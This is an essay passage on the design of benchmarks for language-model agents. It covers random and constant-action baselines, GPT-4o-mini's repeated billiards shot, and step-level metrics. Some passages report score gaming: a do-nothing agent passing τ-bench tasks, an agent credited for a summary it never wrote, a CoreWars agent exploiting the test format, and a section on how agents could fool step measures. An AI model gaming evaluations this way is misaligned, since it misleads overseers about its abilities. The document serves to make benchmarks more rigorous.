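Results on changed rules are hard to interpret without a reference player. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) built a grid game in which the agent must collect three keys and leave through a door. Some tiles follow hidden rules, and conditions such as the chance that a move fails can change partway through an episode. Five models each played 50 random maps at each of three grid sizes. Gemini 3 Pro did best on the smallest grid, with 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash on the middle size, with 42%.

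Only two keys are visible on the map. A third has to come from either a tile with a hidden rule, which yields a key half the time under the right conditions, or a cell with random contents. Even a perfect player could fail through bad luck, and because neither people nor a planner was tested on the same maps, it is unclear how much of the 50% failure rate is due to the agents. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute the changes in ranking between grid sizes to how well each model adapts. Chance alone may explain these changes, because a score of 48% over 50 games has a 95% interval from about 35% to 61%.

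### Swapping the payoffs

Some layout changes stop a habit from earning a high score without making the task harder. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), a set of six games for language models, makes such a change in a game with two slot machines. Each machine has a hidden chance of paying out, and the agent has 50 rounds to work out which is better. If the better machine were always the first, a model that habitually picked the first option would appear to have worked this out. The software therefore shuffles which machine gets which payoffs in each game.

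The score is the number of rounds in which the agent picks the better machine. An agent that always picks the first machine gets 50 in one arrangement and zero in the other, or 25 on average. An agent that learns from the results does equally well in both, because the two arrangements are the same problem with the labels swapped. Any difference between an agent's scores in the two arrangements must come from a preference for one option.

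Wu and colleagues recommend 20 games. A model that always picks the same machine would, by chance, pick the good one in 14 or more of them about 6% of the time. Using each arrangement exactly ten times would remove that luck. Wu and colleagues also shuffle the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors, so that a model that usually plays rock doesn't benefit if rock happens to have the highest payoff.

Billiards has no equally simple swap. If a tester reflected the starting table left to right, GPT-4o-mini's repeated shot would play out in mirror image and win again, because top spin works the same way on both sides.

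### Rerunning the billiards task in four versions

The billiards score could depend on the starting rack, on the habit of repeating one shot, or on both. Testing each combination of two rack setups and two temperatures would separate these effects. The racks would be either fixed, as they nearly were in the original test, or shuffled for every game. The temperature would be either 0.1, as Xu and colleagues set it, or 1, where a model with only a mild preference for one shot would often play others.

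The test could use 400 racks drawn from a published list of seeds. At each temperature, GPT-4o-mini and a player that picks shots at random would each play every rack once. The fixed condition would use one of the original racks. At the low temperature, a few games on that rack are enough to confirm that they all go the same way, but the high temperature requires a few hundred because the shots will vary. With 400 games, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about five percentage points, compared with ten for 100 games.

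These are the most informative possible patterns. "Near random" means close to the random player's win rate on the same racks, which was 48% in the original results.

| Fixed rack, low temperature | Fixed rack, high temperature | Shuffled racks, low temperature | Shuffled racks, high temperature | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Near random | Near random | Near random | One sequence of shots happened to win from one rack |
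| 100% | Lower | High | Lower | Medium speed with top spin is a good shot on most tables |
| 100% | High | Near random | Near random | The fixed rack is easy, and many sequences win from it |
| 100% | High | High | High | The model plays well, or the task is easy for almost any sensible choice of shots |

The first pattern would confirm Xu and colleagues' explanation. The second would indicate that the high score came from a task that tolerates errors rather than from the fixed racks.

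Shuffling the racks at the low temperature can distinguish the first two patterns, whereas raising the temperature on the fixed rack lowers the score in both. The third pattern would look like robustness to anyone who varied only the temperature, because the model would win with many different shots, even though they all started from the same easy layout.

Analyzing the fourth pattern requires the record of shots as well as the win rates. If GPT-4o-mini still chose medium speed and top spin for every table at the low temperature, its wins came from that shot and not from responding to where the balls were. If its choices varied with the table, the next step would be to check whether they won more often than that one shot on the same racks.

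If the budget covers only one of the new conditions, it should be shuffled racks at the low temperature, because that changes only the tables the agent plays and leaves the agent exactly as it was in the original test.

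## What random and constant-action baselines show about a task

A win rate on shuffled racks means little until we know how often a player with no skill wins on the same racks. Testers can measure this with *trivial agents*, short scripts that contain no language model and take almost no compute to run. A script that does nothing shows whether the scoring gives credit for no work. A script that acts at random shows how often luck is enough to win, and a set of scripts that each repeat a different action shows whether repeating one action is enough.

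### Agents that do nothing

τ-bench tests customer-service agents, which talk to a simulated customer, follow a company's rules and can change a database of bookings or orders. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that stopped immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

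The do-nothing agent passes some tasks because the customer asks for something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark checks whether the database ends in the right state and, on some tasks, whether the reply contains certain text. After a correct refusal the database should be unchanged, so an agent that never looked up the ticket passes too. Repeated runs can't reveal the problem, because the do-nothing agent scores 38% on both pass@k and pass^k for every k, which looks like perfect consistency.

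A second script printed the entire database in its reply. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because the grader for some tasks only checks whether the reply contains a piece of text.

Few benchmark developers had checked for this. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and credited only one, GAIA, with reporting a trivial agent, in this case a search engine. Some newer benchmarks include the check. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated office-style tasks, an agent that gives one fixed reply and uses no tools passes none of the 397 validation tasks.

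Without a baseline check, a scoring fault may first appear when a model is tested. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to summarise a book chapter. The agent read the chapter and stopped without writing anything, but it received full credit.

A score of zero for doing nothing shows only that the task doesn't reward inaction. In billiards, a player who never shoots can't pot the 9-ball, but one who shoots at random wins almost half the games.

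### Random choices and fixed scripts

*CogArena* (2026) tests agents on interactive behavioural experiments of the kind psychologists run on people. Its developers wrote a script that presses a random valid key on every trial, and ran it ten times on each of ten tasks. In an early version of this check, random keys passed some measures too easily, so the developers tightened two measures, dropped one and replaced another. After these changes, the random agent still averaged 31.31 overall, partly because it got full marks for reaching the end of every experiment. A model that scored 40 would therefore be less than 9 points above random key-pressing.

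*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) builds the baseline into the score. If s is the agent's score, b the score of uninformative answers and a the best possible score, it reports

(s − b) / (a − b).

If random play counts as zero in billiards, Gemini-2.0-Flash's 75% becomes 52% and GPT-4o's 34.5% becomes −26%. These rescaled scores are easier to interpret than the originals, but GPT-4o-mini still gets 100%.

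A fixed script can also show that the software around a model is doing the task the model is meant to do. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service and removes the duplicates. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The surrounding software already retried failed requests and removed duplicates. The scoring also checked only the form of the submission, so invented records earned as much as correct ones.

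When Zhang and colleagues gave these decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. When they had corrected only the scoring, every model had tied. The billiards task has a similar weakness because the software aims every shot and leaves the model little to decide.

### Why a random baseline can miss a winning habit

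A random player's score averages many different games, whereas a deterministic model on a fixed rack plays the same game every time, so it either always wins or always loses.

Suppose a random player and a deterministic model each have a 48% chance of winning a game. Over 100 games from the same rack, the random player's score has a standard deviation of √(0.48 × 0.52 / 100), or about five percentage points, so it will usually be between 38% and 58%. The deterministic model repeats the same game 100 times, so it scores either zero or 100%, with a standard deviation of √(0.48 × 0.52), or about 50 points. It has a 48% chance of scoring 100%, which the random player would almost never do.

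Random play also has only a one in 27⁸ chance, or about one in 280 billion, of picking medium speed with top spin eight times in a row. DeepPHY's random games therefore provide practically no information about how GPT-4o-mini's policy would do, so a tester has to run that policy to find out.

### The 27 constant policies

Billiards has 27 constant policies, one for each combination of speed and strike point. The simulator is deterministic and the rack is fixed, so one game is enough to test each policy, and testing all 27 takes at most 405 shots. We can also estimate the number of winning policies without playing the games.

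If each policy has the random player's 48% chance of winning from the rack, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one wins is

1 − 0.52²⁷ ≈ 0.99999998.

We would expect 13 of the 27 policies to win. If the games used two racks, as the published scores suggest, each policy would have a 23% chance of winning from both, so about six would have a perfect record.

This table gives the chance that at least one player scores 100% when several players each commit to their own course of play.

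| Independent players | One rack | Two racks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 23% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% |
| 17 | 99.998% | 98.8% |
| 27 | 99.999998% | 99.9% |

Both assumptions are crude. Some constant policies surely do worse than random play, because a player who always shoots softly may never move the balls out of a bad position. Similar shots may also lead to similar games, so the 27 policies could be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The conclusion is less secure on two racks, but on one rack it holds even if the assumptions are well off. If each policy had only a 20% chance of winning, the chance that at least one wins would still be 99.8%. If the 27 were equivalent to only four independent policies, each with a 48% chance, it would be 93%.

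When the racks vary, the best constant policy becomes hard to beat as a baseline, but the tester may pick a policy that was only lucky. If all 27 policies had a true win rate of 48%, the best of them over 100 independent racks would score about 58% by chance. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the best policy on one set of racks and scoring it on another.

Testers can often try every constant action even when the set of actions is larger. PHYRE, the ball-placing environment, has 25 positions and five ball sizes, so a tester could try all 125 fixed placements on each of the 1,000 puzzles. When the agent writes free text or code, testers can't list every constant policy and have to choose a few obvious ones.

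Zhang and colleagues recommend running these baselines before testing any models. In one version of their benchmark, a model's only real decision was whether to retry or skip after a fault. The models never skipped in 120 episodes, so the results couldn't show whether they chose well. When a limit on requests made skipping worthwhile, the models skipped in 38 of 120 episodes. Their scores fell as the pressure increased, but a script that always retried lost even more, so the limit alone could explain the drop even if the models made no bad decisions.

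### One perfect score among 17 models

The same calculation applies to the models. Xu and colleagues mention 17 in the text and list 16 in the results, but the difference hardly matters here. If each of 17 models had committed to one course of play, the chance of at least one perfect score would have been 1 − 0.52¹⁷, or 99.998%, on a single rack and 98.8% on two. A reader should therefore compare GPT-4o-mini's top score with that of the luckiest of 17 unskilled players, whereas the random baseline describes an average one.

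The published scores don't exactly fit this explanation. Seventeen models that each stuck to fixed play should have produced about eight perfect scores if tested on one rack, or four if tested on two, and at least as many zeros. With the plain prompt, one model scored perfectly and none scored zero. Most of the models also had scores, such as 67% or 29%, that fixed play on one or two racks can't produce, so they must have varied their play.

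It is safer to count only the four results that Xu and colleagues attribute to fixed outputs. Four committed players have a 93% chance of at least one perfect score on one rack and a 65% chance on two. These are much lower odds than for 17, but a perfect score is still more likely than not, even without any knowledge of billiards.

### An ignorant agent can match any score in a fixed environment

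A short proof shows that the problem can also arise outside billiards. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) studies a kind of deterministic agent that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had used to define machine intelligence. The agent is a function that takes all the rewards and observations so far and returns the next action. The environment is a function that takes all the actions so far and returns the next reward and observation.

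For any deterministic agent A and deterministic environment e, there is an agent B that ignores everything it observes and earns the same total reward in e. B plays the same sequence of actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that A plays in e. Since the environment responds only to actions, B gets the same reward as A at every step, so the totals are equal.

This applies even if A is the best possible player, so no score in a single deterministic environment can distinguish an agent that plans from one that replays a planner's actions. Alexander concludes that no such environment can measure intelligence on its own, and then compares agents across infinitely many environments.

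The proof doesn't show how hard it is to find a good recording, because B is built from actions that A has already found. B also doesn't have to follow a constant policy. Many games can't be won by repeating one action, so testers have to run the constant policies to learn whether any of them wins.

Adding a second layout can make B fail, because the recorded actions may not work there. But a slightly better agent could recognise the layout and replay the right recording, as the Brute does on Atari games with random waits. This could work even on a published list of 100 layouts, so the test needs layouts that the agent's developers haven't seen.

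### The case for a simple rule

GPT-4o-mini may deserve its score. If one shot wins every game, there is no reason to play another, and settling on a simple rule that works is a skill. Scoring simple solutions lower would reward needless complexity.

In some games, repeating one action is right. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games with hidden information, including two forms of poker. They computed a near-optimal reference strategy for each game, then checked whether a model ever changed its action when the situation changed but the legal moves stayed the same.

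At temperature zero, 46 combinations of model, game and opponent gave usable evidence, and in 16 of them the model always chose the same action. In six of those 16, the reference strategy also always chose the same action, mainly in Dark Hex, a board game in which the players can't see each other's pieces, played here on a two-by-two board. In the other ten, the reference strategy varied its action. For example, Mistral's model chose the same action in Leduc poker whatever cards it held, although good play depends on the cards. Repeating one action is a fault only where better play would vary, so a tester needs to compare the model with a good player as well as trivial ones.

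Many of these habits also disappeared when the temperature or prompt changed slightly. At a temperature of 0.2, the number of combinations with a constant action fell from 16 to five. One model, OLMo, never varied its action in Kuhn poker, although it had varied its action at most decisions with an earlier version of the prompt. It is hard to credit a model with choosing a rule for good reasons if such small changes remove the rule.

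GPT-4o-mini played medium speed with top spin from the first shot and never tried anything else, so it can't have chosen that shot by comparing results. By contrast, an agent described in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* searched for a winning strategy. Its task was to write a program for CoreWars, a game in which programs fight each other inside a simulated computer. The test ran 100 rounds against each fixed opponent and kept some memory between rounds. The agent's program tried two ready-made strategies in the early rounds, then stuck with whichever won more. Working this out took real skill at exploiting the test's format, but the task was to design one strong program.

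GPT-4o-mini pocketed the 9-ball every time, and anyone who only needed to win from those racks could use its policy. But the score is weak evidence of anything more. On one rack, a planner that always wins is only about twice as likely (1/0.48) to get a perfect score as a player that blindly repeats a shot with a 48% chance of winning each rack. On two racks the planner is about four times as likely to do so, and on 100 independent racks more than 10³¹ times. A factor of two or four can't support a claim about planning or physical understanding, especially when every recorded shot was the same.

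The score doesn't prove that a model is incapable of physical reasoning either. GPT-4o-mini's choices didn't change with the table, but it might have been able to use the table under another prompt. Xu and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they write that models with fixed outputs "lack genuine physical reasoning ability".

### Signs that a model chose its rule for good reasons

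GPT-4o-mini may have chosen its shot because of the order in which the prompt lists the options. The prompt lists the speeds as low, medium and high, and the strike points as top left, top, top right and so on, so medium speed and top spin are both second in their lists. If shuffling the lists changed the model's shot to whatever was now second, the model would be choosing by position rather than by how the shot would play. When Kingston and colleagues reordered the options in their games, most of the results suggested a preference for particular labels rather than particular positions. A tester should therefore also rename the options while keeping their effects the same.

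If the model chooses the same shot after both changes, the next test is to give it positions where that shot is a bad choice. A tester could try all 27 shots from each position in the simulator and collect the positions where medium speed with top spin doesn't pot the 9-ball immediately but another shot does. If only one of the 27 works, a random guess would find it about 4% of the time. A model that found it much more often would be using the ball positions, and its usual shot elsewhere would look more like a considered default.

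Top spin is a natural test case because the prompt calls potting the white ball a foul. When the target ball sits directly between the white ball and a pocket, top spin can send both balls in. A model that understood its own rule should often abandon it in that position and choose bottom spin.

Testers can also check whether a model's actions fit its stated beliefs. Kingston and colleagues asked each model, in a separate request, how likely the opponent was to hold each possible hand or hidden position. They then calculated the best actions given those probabilities and counted how often the model had chosen one of them. Random choices match one of these best actions from 12% of the time in Liar's Dice to 50% in Kuhn poker, so the researchers subtracted the chance rate.

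Where the models' actions mostly changed with the situation, agreement between stated beliefs and actions was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen's model, 17 above for Mistral's, and 4 below for OLMo. The prompts asking for beliefs described the opponent differently from the prompts asking for actions, which may explain some of the mismatches. Where a model's action did not depend on the situation, Kingston and colleagues treat any agreement as coincidence, because a model that always makes the same move will sometimes state a belief that happens to justify it.

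## Scoring the steps as well as the outcome

GPT-4o-mini played the same shot every time at billiards. Xu and colleagues discovered this from the record of its actions, since the win rate didn't show it. Their benchmark's main metrics all measure outcomes.

Good players, too, can get the same outcome in different ways. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, tested models on map puzzles that both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every time. The two models explored about equally for the first half of an episode. After that, Opus tended to head for the goal through squares it already knew, while Gemini kept exploring new ones, even where the two routes were equally long. Neither habit is a mistake, but they might lead to different results on a harder map.

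### Variety and response to the position

The easiest property to measure is how varied the actions are. If an agent picks action a in a share p(a) of its steps, the entropy of its actions, in bits, is

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

An agent that always plays the same shot has an entropy of zero. One that plays all 27 billiards shots equally often has an entropy of log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits.

When an agent moves around a space, testers can count how often it returns to places it has already seen. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) does this for agents exploring an image they can only partly see. In one of its harder settings, GPT-5.6-Terra took 61.4 moves and had a revisit rate of 46.1%. In the same setting, Claude Fable 5 covered 76.6% of the pen strokes with few revisits.

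Too little variety can hurt performance. In one task in *Failing to Explore* (2026), a model has a limited number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden landscape. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often settled on a minor peak early and used most of its remaining queries nearby. Simple scripts that divided their queries between exploring and exploiting beat the models on every task.

Entropy alone is a poor grade, though, because a random player gets the highest score. A better question is whether the choice depends on the position. *Mutual information* measures this as

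I = H(A) − H(A|S),

where H(A) is the entropy of the actions overall and H(A|S) is the average entropy that remains once we know the position. Suppose an agent sees two positions equally often. If it always plays softly in one and hard in the other, H(A) is 1 bit, H(A|S) is zero and I is 1 bit. If it tosses a coin in both, H(A) is still 1 bit, but so is H(A|S), and I is zero.

The record of a fixed game is easy to misread. A player with a memorised sequence always makes its third shot in the third position, so the shot seems to depend on the position. The table gives the values for an eight-shot game, with enough data to ignore sampling noise.

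| Policy | Variety (bits) | Dependence in the record of one fixed game | Dependence when a tester picks positions at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shot throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random shots | 4.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorised sequence of eight different shots | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Planner whose best shot differs in all eight positions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the last column identifies the planner. To fill it in, the tester has to choose the positions rather than rely on those the agent reached in its own play.

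Scoring the steps needn't take much computation. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) compares agents by what they would do at points along fixed trajectories, without running them in the environment, and reports that agents with similar choices also behave alike when run. However, an agent choosing its own actions would reach different situations, and the error from ignoring this grows with every step. That error hardly matters for the narrower question of whether a model's choices depend on the table.

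### Steps that change something

Li and colleagues measure whether each step has an effect. In GVGAI-LLM, their collection of small video games, a step is *meaningful* if

(Δreward ≠ 0) or (Δstate ≠ 0),

that is, if the action changes the score or visibly changes the game. Doing nothing doesn't count, and neither does walking into a wall. Moves that cancel out within four steps don't count either. If an agent takes four steps down a corridor, walks into a wall three times, waits once, then steps left and straight back again, four of its ten steps are meaningful.

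GPT-4o-mini's results show that this ratio is only loosely related to winning. The model won every run of Surround, though only 22.1% of its steps were meaningful. If Surround follows the usual rules, where each player steers a growing line and loses by hitting something, the opponent may have crashed first. In a game listed as "Witnessprote", 98.8% of the model's steps were meaningful, but it never won.

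The benchmark's overall score is an equally weighted average of the meaningful-step ratio, the number of steps (fewer is better), the reward and the win rate. The model always won Surround and always lost Witnessprote, yet Surround scores 0.349 and Witnessprote 0.352. This is odd, even though the score isn't really meant for comparing games, since rewards are normalised separately for each one.

Li and colleagues defend the equal weights by showing that the components overlap little. Over 2,250 episodes, the largest correlation was 0.62, between the number of steps and the distance travelled, and wins correlated with the meaningful-step ratio at only 0.21. I don't think this supports the weights. The correlation table includes distance, which isn't in the overall score, and leaves out reward, which is. Low correlations also only show that the measures differ, not that they belong in the score,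 since a column of random numbers would have low correlations too.

In Li and colleagues' most striking result, the longest run of steps without a change of position averaged 137 in lost episodes and 14 in won ones. They describe these runs as wall-bumping loops from which the agent can't recover. Some of the gap must have other causes, since lost episodes tend to last longer and weak models may both bump into walls and lose for unrelated reasons. The share of steps without movement differs much less, at 62% in lost episodes and 46% in won ones.

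Agents reversed their previous move slightly more often in the episodes they won (18.1% of steps) than in the others (15.1%). Li and colleagues read this as a sign of exploration, with the agent abandoning a failed plan to try another. But the highest rates came almost entirely from the human-designed Sokoban levels, which the models hardly ever won. On one of them, 74.5% of Gemini-3-flash's steps undid the step before. A fair measure has to allow some backtracking, because it can be a sensible way to search in some games even if it is aimless in others.

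### Exploration and exploitation errors

Park and colleagues' map puzzles allow an agent's steps to be scored as well as its outcome. The agent moves around a grid and sees only its own square and the directions open to it. Some squares hold tasks, and a task may require the agent to complete others first. The tasks have random four-character names so that a model can't guess their order from general knowledge. Park and colleagues ran 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at temperature zero, with 216 episodes each.

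The scoring method checks each move against the squares worth reaching at that step, rather than against one ideal route. If no known task is ready, these targets are the unvisited squares, and the agent has to *explore*. If the final task is ready, its square is the only target, and the agent has to *exploit* what it knows. If other tasks are ready and unvisited squares remain, the agent can do either. A move counts as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any target.

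This rule alone would let an agent pace up and down forever between two targets, because every move brings it closer to one of them. So where there are several targets, Park and colleagues also keep a "stale score",

S = c + e + n,

which restarts whenever the agent makes progress. Here c is the number of separate loops in its path, e counts crossings between the same two squares beyond the second, and n counts visits to the same square beyond the second. A move that raises S is an error even if it approaches a target.

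Suppose an agent moves along a row of three squares, A, B and C. If it walks from A to C and back to A, it receives no penalty, since looking into a dead end and returning is reasonable. If it then steps onto B again, it has visited B three times and crossed between A and B three times, so S rises from 0 to 2 and the step counts as an error.

Across the 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for nearly all of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.947), while the exploitation error rate accounted for almost none (R² = 0.006). As Park and colleagues recognise, much of this result follows from the task. An agent can't complete a task it hasn't found, and one that finds very little has few chances to exploit badly. The R² of 0.947 is also based on model averages, so exploration errors may not predict success in single episodes this well.

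Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence. Adding a sentence that told GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, while a sentence favouring exploitation lowered it to 50%. In another experiment, the software gave GPT-4.1 a running summary of visited squares and available tasks. Success rose from 63% to 93%, although the summary contained only information the model had already received. Evidently, much of the model's trouble was keeping track of where it had been.

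### The quality of each choice

If testers can calculate the best action, they can grade every choice by how much less reward it earns than that action. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) does this for slot-machine games with *cumulative regret*, the total reward lost by not picking the best machine each time.

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) splits the loss in two. Let R* be the best possible reward, R_known the best reward available from what the agent has discovered, and R the reward it actually gets. Then

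R* − R = (R* − R_known) + (R_known − R).

If the best machine pays 10 points, the best one the agent has tried pays 7, and the agent earns 6, then the agent lost 3 points by exploring too little and 1 by using its knowledge badly.

Scoring a model by whether each move matches a recorded expert's, as in the Procgen tests described earlier, penalizes different moves that are just as good. Scoring by regret avoids this because two equally good moves both have a regret of zero.

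### Does the model understand why it is winning?

Agents can also explain their moves, and *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, ACL 2025) checks these explanations because a model could write nonsense, pick a good move anyway and win.

Seventeen models played eight games, including Othello, Pong, Connect4, tic-tac-toe and poker, with 20 matches between each pair. Before every move, a model had to answer two or three set questions about the position, and a program checked the answers. In Surround, for example, the model reported what was in the four neighbouring squares, which moves were possible, and which of those left a path of at least ten empty squares.

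Each model gets an outcome score from −1 to 1, where zero means as many wins as losses in most of the games, and a step score from 0 to 1 for its answers. Averaged over all the games, the two scores agree well, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 17 models. GPT-4o came first on both, with 0.42 for outcomes and 0.52 for steps.

A model can have a high step score and a low outcome score in the same game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best step score on Pong, 0.97, but an outcome score of only 0.12. Lin and colleagues watched the recordings and found that it predicted the ball's position correctly, then kept trying to centre the paddle there, although the prompt told it to use the paddle's corner. The game skips frames, so exact centring was sometimes impossible, and the paddle jittered around the spot and missed the ball.

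Claude 3 Sonnet did the opposite at Connect4. Its outcome score was 0.27, so it won clearly more often than it lost. But its step score was 0.01, so its wins didn't come from answering the questions correctly.

In a smaller experiment that supports this, Lin and colleagues played models given the set questions against the same models given a prompt that asked only for a move. GPT-4o won 18 of 20 tic-tac-toe matches with the questions, so working through them evidently improved its play. Claude 3 Sonnet won 11 of 20 Connect4 matches with the questions, about what would be expected by chance.

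A low step score doesn't always mean a lack of understanding. The questions come from strategy guides written for people, so a model that plays well by another method would score poorly on them.

### Milestones

Some games are so long that almost no agent finishes them. Testers can then give credit for intermediate goals:

S = milestones reached / all milestones.

An agent that reaches two of eight scores 25%.

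*GameVerse* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores steps this way in seven of its 15 commercial games, including Civilization VI and Red Dead Redemption 2. Gemini 3 Pro watches a video of a skilled player and lists the important events, such as founding the first city. People check the list. Gemini then looks through frames from the agent's game and marks which events occurred.

In the adventure game Genshin Impact, all seven models scored 14.3%, or one milestone out of seven. A random player reached none, and people new to the game averaged 63%. Scoring milestones therefore distinguishes the models from random play, which scoring only complete success might not have done, but it doesn't distinguish the models from each other.

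Milestones can also measure how widely an agent explores. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) lets agents explore for up to 100 steps without a task and counts the checkpoints they reach. Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks cut its average checkpoint coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. A success rate wouldn't reveal this narrower exploration and might even rise because of it.

For a repeated strategy, though, milestones have the same weakness as wins, because each milestone is an earlier outcome. A billiards player that pots three balls by luck on the way to the 9-ball would get credit for three milestones.

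### What to look for in the billiards record

The spread of choices, measured as entropy, is the simplest to report. Its maximum is log₂ 3 (1.58 bits) for speed and log₂ 9 (3.17 bits) for strike point. GPT-4o-mini scores zero on both. Reporting the same two values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini-2.0-Flash would help show whether those models adjusted their play.

The position of the white ball after each shot is a better sign of planning. Because the software does the aiming, where the white ball stops determines which way the next target ball will travel. A tester could count how many of the 27 next shots would pot a ball from there, then compare that number with the average for all 27 shots the player could have chosen. That takes 27 × 27 = 729 simulated shots per position. A player that regularly beats the average is either planning ahead or favouring a shot that generally leaves the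 white ball well placed.

To tell those two apart, the tester can again use positions where the player's usual shot is a bad choice, and add a control in which only an irrelevant ball has moved. A player that reads the table will change its shot when the usual one is bad and mostly keep it in the control. Judging by its games, GPT-4o-mini would keep its shot in both cases. A model that reacts to any change in the picture would switch in both, and its varied shots could easily be mistaken for planning.

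A program could also check each prediction a model makes under DeepPHY's prediction prompt against the simulator's result. A model that always plays the same shot but correctly predicts a different result on each table has learned more about billiards than its choice of shots suggests.

### Ways to fool the measures

Effects are the easiest to get without skill. Almost every billiards shot moves a ball, so GPT-4o-mini's meaningful-step ratio would be close to 100%. Combined with its perfect win rate, that would give it an excellent overall score in GVGAI-LLM. An agent that stands still and fires in Aliens would also do well, because each new bullet changes the grid. But GVGAI-LLM also measures how often an agent is stuck by counting steps in which its position doesn't change, and the same agent would do very badly on that measure.

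Counting repeats has the opposite fault, because repetition is sometimes right. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory where every test returns a noisy reading. One high reading may be luck, so a good researcher tests promising candidates again. Three of the models used most of their allotted tests to re-test candidates, while another relied too readily on single readings in one of the datasets. Identifying either mistake requires some idea of how much re-testing is right. In billiards, the comparable standard is how often the best shot changes from one position to the next.

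A model's written reasoning may have nothing to do with its choice of move, as Claude 3 Sonnet's Connect4 wins suggest. Testers can check by editing the reasoning before the model picks its move. If they change "the white ball will follow the target into the pocket" to "the white ball will stop short" and the model still picks the same shot, that sentence probably didn't affect the choice.

Judge models make mistakes too. Between 0% and 17% of the milestones that Gemini listed for each game in GameVerse were inaccurate, so people had to check them. Its scores for the agents' games differed from human scores by up to 14%, mostly because it missed events between the sampled frames. Zhang, Liu and colleagues list reliance on a single judge model as a limitation. Programs that check steps are more consistent, but they can still apply a questionable rule, such as the ten empty squares in Surround.

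Once developers train or tune an agent on a measure, the agent can score well on it without playing any better. Choosing spins at random raises the entropy. Walking in a large circle goes undetected in GVGAI-LLM's four-step window, although Park and colleagues' stale score, which counts loops, would catch it. An agent could also learn to write the correct answers to Lin and colleagues' questions and then ignore those answers when it plays. Testers should therefore keep some step measures for diagnosis and not train or tune agents on them.

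### Measuring the gain from looking at the table

The two most reliable of these measures are whether an agent's choices respond to positions that the tester picks and how good those choices are according to an exact simulator. Each makes up for the other's main weakness. If an agent responds to the position in a pointless way, the simulator will rate its shots no better than average. A constant policy can have good average quality if its one shot is good nearly everywhere, but testing it on different positions will show that its choice doesn't change.

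They can be combined into one number. Let Q(s, a) be the chance of winning after shot a from position s, with some standard way of playing the shots that follow. The gain from looking at the table is then

average of Q(s, the agent's shot) − average of Q(s, the best constant shot),

where both averages run over the same fresh positions. Here is an example with two positions and two shots.

| | Top spin | Bottom spin |
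|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 80% | 40% |
| Position 2 | 30% | 70% |

Always playing the same shot wins 55% of the time on average, whichever shot it is. A player that picks the right shot in each position wins 75%, a gain of 20 points. Choosing at random also wins 55%, so it gains nothing here. With more shots to choose from, random play would usually do worse than the best constant shot.

No constant policy can score above zero, however often it wins. An agent can raise its score only by choosing better shots for the positions it faces, which is the skill being tested. Good players aren't penalised for repeating shots, because the best possible gain shows how much a player could win by looking at the table. If that maximum is close to zero, one shot is nearly always best and the task can't test whether a player responds to the table.

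The choice of standard play affects how much credit a shot gets. If random shots follow, a shot that sets up the next one gets too little credit, because the random player will usually waste the opportunity. Searching all 729 two-shot combinations would give such shots more of the credit they deserve.

All this requires a short list of actions and a simulator that testers can restart from any position. Commercial games usually offer neither, but testers can still change what the agent sees and check whether its action changes. They can also use milestones that people have verified as a rough guide to progress.
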